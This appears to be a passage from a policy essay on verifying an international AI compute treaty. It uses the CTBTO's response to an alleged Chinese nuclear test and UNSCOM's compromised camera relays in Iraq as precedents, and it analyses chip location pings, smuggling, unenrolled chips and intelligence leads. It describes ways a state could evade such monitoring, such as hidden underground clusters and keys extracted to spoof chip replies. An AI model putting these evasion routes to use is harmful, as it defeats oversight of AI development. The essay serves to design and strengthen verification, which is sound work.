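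The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, replied the same day that the monitoring system had detected no event at that time consistent with a nuclear test explosion, and that more detailed analyses since then had not changed this (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). He added that the system can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. On 11 February, China's ambassador in Vienna used Floyd's statement to rebut the accusation, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

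Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said on 17 February that a station in Kazakhstan had measured a magnitude 2.75 explosion about 720 kilometres away, at China's Lop Nur test site. He thought the data fitted neither an earthquake nor a mining blast. The station belongs to the CTBTO's network, so this part of the American case rested on data that China, like every signatory, had a right to see.

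Floyd (2026) issued a second statement that day. At 9:18 UTC the system had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart". Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and he said nobody could confidently identify their cause from these data alone. The two statements are consistent, but someone who read only the first might think the stations had recorded nothing. A chip inspectorate's first reply should therefore include what it recorded and what it could have missed.

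Outside experts have not settled the question either. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, found a pattern of seismic waves that an explosion could have produced. But its head of seismology said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that the signal was weak and recorded at only one station, so it could have been natural. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by the American think tank CSIS, found nothing conclusive in the images.

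Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, re-examined the CTBTO's archived data for 21 to 23 June with a more sensitive method, which searches for signals that resemble those of known events nearby. He found 30 small events in the region. Only one was in the organisation's reviewed bulletin, and it was too strong to be the alleged test. The timing suggests that most of the events came from mines and other industry. They are only candidates until an analyst reviews them, but Kitov could not have looked for them if the CTBTO had deleted its records after a year.

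Rombach's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) takes the accusation more seriously. The US State Department estimates from the seismic signal that the explosion was equivalent to 10 tons of TNT, though nobody has independently verified this. If a cavity muffled the explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, the true yield would be 200 to 400 tons, which Rombach considers too large for the experiments the treaty allows. He suggests that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing.

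This argument is weaker than it looks. The higher figure assumes that China used a cavity to hide an explosion, so it can't be evidence that China did so. The two locations in Floyd's statement are also about 59 kilometres apart, but a cavity would collapse where the explosion had been. Estimated locations for such faint signals may be badly wrong, so a collapse is still possible. Rombach himself calls the evidence inconclusive. He notes that the United States could clarify matters by releasing more information but has understandable reasons to protect its sources.

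The CTBTO's own data let it reply within hours, confirm that something had shaken the ground at the time the Americans gave, and avoid endorsing either government's conclusion. But the data could not reveal the cause. Floyd (2026) told the Conference on Disarmament on 23 February that the monitoring system "was never meant to stand alone" (*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*). The treaty also provides for consultations and on-site inspections, but only once it enters into force. An AI inspectorate that had chip data but no right to visit would likewise be able to confirm that something had happened but not determine the cause.

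It helped that the station was in Kazakhstan rather than China. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, cites a 2020 US report that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors. If a host state blocked reports from the chips, a chip inspectorate would have no foreign stations to fall back on.

The United States is also still improving its own methods. On 30 September it set off an underground chemical explosion to get better at detecting small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

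### Half a million chips that never report

The CTBTO can miss explosions below about 500 tonnes. A chip inspectorate would miss whatever happened on chips that were not enrolled. Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips and 95% of them report. That sounds thorough, but it leaves

10,000,000 × 0.05 = 500,000

chips that the inspectorate can't see. They would be enough for five very large training clusters of 100,000 chips each, or for 50 clusters of 10,000. The table below shows how quickly the unseen chips could reach the MIRI draft's upper limit on training runs if they worked as a single cluster, at the speed assumed earlier.

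| Share of chips enrolled | Chips unseen | Clusters of 10,000 they could fill | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500,000 | 50 | 34 minutes |
| 99% | 100,000 | 10 | 2.8 hours |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 1 | 28 hours |
| 99.99% | 1,000 | None | 12 days |

Even at 99.99%, an inspectorate that relied on chip reports alone could miss a forbidden run. The times are so short partly because the MIRI limit is low. The most powerful AI systems of 2024 took about ten times as much computing to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). If a treaty set its limit there, 1,000 unseen chips would need about four months to reach it, giving inspectors much more time to find them.

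The unseen chips would not normally work together. Many would be in university laboratories or small companies, and some would be broken. Half a million chips scattered in groups of ten are less worrying than 10,000 in one hall. But a state that planned to break the treaty would prefer unseen chips, because enrolled chips report, and would try to gather them in one place. A clean record for the 9.5 million enrolled chips is therefore only weak evidence about the rest.

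The inspectorate would not know that 95% of the chips were enrolled. It could count the enrolled chips exactly but would have to estimate the total from factory and sales records. If that estimate were 2% too low, the inspectorate would overlook 200,000 chips.

### Smuggled chips and chips from other factories

Smuggling is one way for chips to escape enrolment. In 2025 Transformer cited a Financial Times investigation which found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. The MIRI draft implies a price of about $31,250 per H100. At that price, $1 billion would buy 32,000 chips, and a year of smuggling at the same pace would bring in 128,000. The real number may be lower, since newer chips cost more and smugglers charge extra.

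Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that some shipments contain only a handful of GPUs, while others contain 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. A single shipment of 10,000 would be enough for the 28-hour run in the table.

These figures come from efforts to get around US export controls, and a treaty would change the market. Transformer expects relaxed controls on some Nvidia chips to reduce demand for smuggled ones. A limit on training would probably increase that demand again, because a chip unknown to inspectors would be especially valuable.

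Enrolment helps if smugglers take a chip that is already reporting. If a chip in Malaysia stops reporting in June, the inspectorate knows which chip is missing and roughly when it disappeared, though not where it went. The inspectorate has no such record of a chip that smugglers took before it was enrolled.

Chips from outside the monitored supply chain are harder to estimate. Transformer described Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips, as far behind its American competitors in quality and scale, but also mentioned reported Chinese efforts to triple AI chip production the following year. An inspectorate would need to know how many chips those efforts would produce, and only the factories and perhaps the Chinese government could say for certain.

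A state that makes its own chips can divert some as they leave the factory, and no foreign seller will have a record of them, as with Iran's centrifuges. Wasil and colleagues propose inspecting chip factories to check how much they produce. This would address the problem better than any amount of reporting by the chips.

### Where the other leads would come from

The inspectorate could look for some hidden data centres itself. Commercial satellites can show details less than a metre across, and infrared images can reveal the heat from a large data centre. The IAEA already uses satellite images to plan inspections. But Wasil and colleagues warn that a state could build underground and pump the heat into a large body of water.

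Electricity use is another clue. An H100 draws about 700 watts at full power, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling. With data from the local grid, the inspectorate could look for unexplained demand of that size, although a data centre inside a power plant would be hard to pick out. The host state would have to provide the data or let the inspectorate install meters; otherwise the inspectorate would depend on another government's intelligence.

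Customs and bank records can reveal chips on their way to a hidden site. A sudden rise in GPU imports to a region with few declared data centres, or a large payment to a chip maker from an unknown company, would be a good reason to ask questions. Speed matters because the shell companies that relabel and ship smuggled chips then disappear, according to Grunewald. Much of this information doesn't have to come from intelligence agencies. A treaty could require customs authorities to send the inspectorate their records of chip shipments every week.

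Whistleblowers can report things that no sensor would detect, such as the purpose of a training run. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. Wasil and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which three people who had exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received $83 million, a fifth of the settlement. An AI inspectorate might have no fines to share, so governments would have to fund the rewards, and probably offer asylum too.

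A state could also cut its engineers off from outsiders. Regular in-person interviews would make that harder at declared sites, but the inspectorate can't arrange interviews at a site it doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues add that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

Inspectors with a right to enter could follow up all these leads, but they would need an address. Sometimes only an intelligence agency would have one, from an intercepted call, a hacked computer or an agent inside the project. The inspectorate should not collect such intelligence itself, because few governments would admit inspectors who might also be hacking their ministries. Baker and colleagues note that a state may be able to gather intelligence without anyone's cooperation, but that other countries struggle to verify what it finds.

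An inspectorate would therefore still need national intelligence, mainly to find undeclared sites. It could reduce its dependence on any one country by accepting tips from every party and recording who sent each one. If nine out of ten tips came from Washington, it would at least know that its list of suspects might be lopsided.

### The UN's cameras in Iraq

An inspectorate can also depend on intelligence services without realising it. The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM had its own data stream, from cameras at Iraqi industrial sites whose pictures were relayed by radio to its Baghdad office, but it relied on governments for much of its equipment and most of its experts.

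In March 1999 The Washington Post reported that the American technicians who installed and maintained the relays had been intelligence operatives. It said the relay stations contained hidden antennas, unknown to UNSCOM, that picked up Iraqi military communications. It cited US government employees and documents about the classified operation.

The claim about hidden antennas rests mainly on the Post's unnamed sources, but other parts of the story have firmer support. UNSCOM had itself listened to Iraqi communications, with help from several governments, to learn how Iraq was hiding its weapons. Scott Ritter, a former chief inspector, has described that operation firsthand, and US officials told reporters in January 1999 that American agents had worked on UNSCOM's teams. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, denied that it had spied for anyone, and the US government said its help was meant to support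 disarmament.

The inspectors had already left Iraq when the spying reports appeared, having withdrawn in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country. But Iraq had long called them spies, and it could now cite American newspapers as support. A year after the inspectors left, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, which employed its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments. Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002. The spying reports explain only part of that delay, because the political quarrel over sanctions and bombing would have kept inspectors out for some time anyway.

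If the Post was right, the cameras could have sent UNSCOM genuine pictures while somebody else used the relays to spy. A signature on each picture would not have revealed the antennas. Under an AI treaty, the host state should be able to choose some of the inspectorate's devices at random and take them apart before the rest go into its data centres. Engineers from at least two rival countries should also be present whenever anyone installs or repairs a device.

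### The suppliers an inspectorate would still need

The chip designer would be the hardest supplier for the inspectorate to replace. Nvidia's firmware would have to answer the pings. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that such a system could be ready in as little as six months, but the inspectorate could not install it without Nvidia's help. Nvidia also holds the root keys, and it could later delay an update or stop supporting older chips, for business reasons or because the US government told it to. Separate monitoring devices would reduce this dependence, but the inspectorate would still need someone to design and build them.

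The inspectorate could also come to depend on whoever owns the servers that time the pings. Using Google's cloud servers, as the H100 demonstration did, would be a cheap way to start. But China would then have to trust an American company's clocks, and the United States would object to Alibaba's servers for the same reason. The inspectorate should own at least some servers in each region, which it could easily afford if the IAPS cost estimates are right. It could still check its measurements against Google's, because a large disagreement about the same chip would show that one of them was wrong.

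A new inspectorate would find it harder to get engineers than servers, because few people outside a small number of companies and governments know how a large AI cluster behaves. It would be tempted to borrow staff, as UNSCOM did. Borrowed staff may expect to return to their old employers, which would make it hard to offend them. Permanent jobs at competitive salaries would cost more but would be worth it for the people who analyse the data and maintain the devices. Training enough specialists from countries such as Malaysia would take years, so it should begin well before they are needed under the treaty.

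The inspectorate would also need money from the states it monitors. Rombach reports that the US contribution to the CTBTO for 2026 was still outstanding in August. If a late payment forces an inspectorate to postpone repairs or leave jobs vacant, it can have the same effect as a punishment for an unwelcome finding, even if it isn't meant as one. A reserve covering two years of running costs would make such pressure less effective.

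### Which tips the chip data could settle

Chip data are most useful for checking an accusation about enrolled chips at a specific site and date. Suppose the United States claims that 2,000 enrolled chips left a data centre in Kuala Lumpur for China in June. The inspectorate's records show that each chip replied to a nearby server within 10 milliseconds throughout the month. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, this puts every chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server, while Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 kilometres away.

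The claim is then almost certainly false, unless someone extracted the keys from the chips and used other computers to answer challenges in their place. Inspectors could check for this by visiting the data centre. A replica with the right label might fool a visitor, as allegedly happened in the Super Micro case, but it could not sign a challenge without the key.

The data are less conclusive when they support an accusation. If K-17 had 400,000 unverified chip-hours, the cause could be a forbidden run or a long series of equipment failures. Inspectors would still need the stored traffic or a witness to find out which.

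| Tip | What reports from enrolled chips could show | What else inspectors would need |
|---|---|---|
| A declared site ran a forbidden job in March | Whether enough chip-hours were unverified | Stored traffic, interviews and a visit |
| Enrolled chips left Malaysia for China | Whether each chip still replied from nearby | A visit to rule out extracted keys |
| A company used an approved model for a forbidden purpose | Very little | Stored prompts and staff interviews |
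| A state is training a model on undeclared chips | Nothing directly | An address from satellites, whistleblowers or intelligence, then a visit |
| A factory makes more chips than it reports | Nothing about chips it never enrolled | Factory inspections and suppliers' records |

An innocent state can't use chip data to disprove a vague accusation. If the United States said that China was training a forbidden model somewhere on undeclared chips, perfect records from every enrolled chip in China would not refute the claim. China could invite inspectors, but it would first need to know where they wanted to look. Governments also don't always accept such invitations. Rombach notes that the Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognised nuclear powers to the US test site in Nevada, and that China and Russia declined.

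A treaty could therefore require a government to give the inspectorate a place and approximate dates, in confidence if necessary, before demanding an inspection. The government could keep its sources secret. If it refused to give even a location, the inspectorate should tell the other parties that it had received a claim it could not check.
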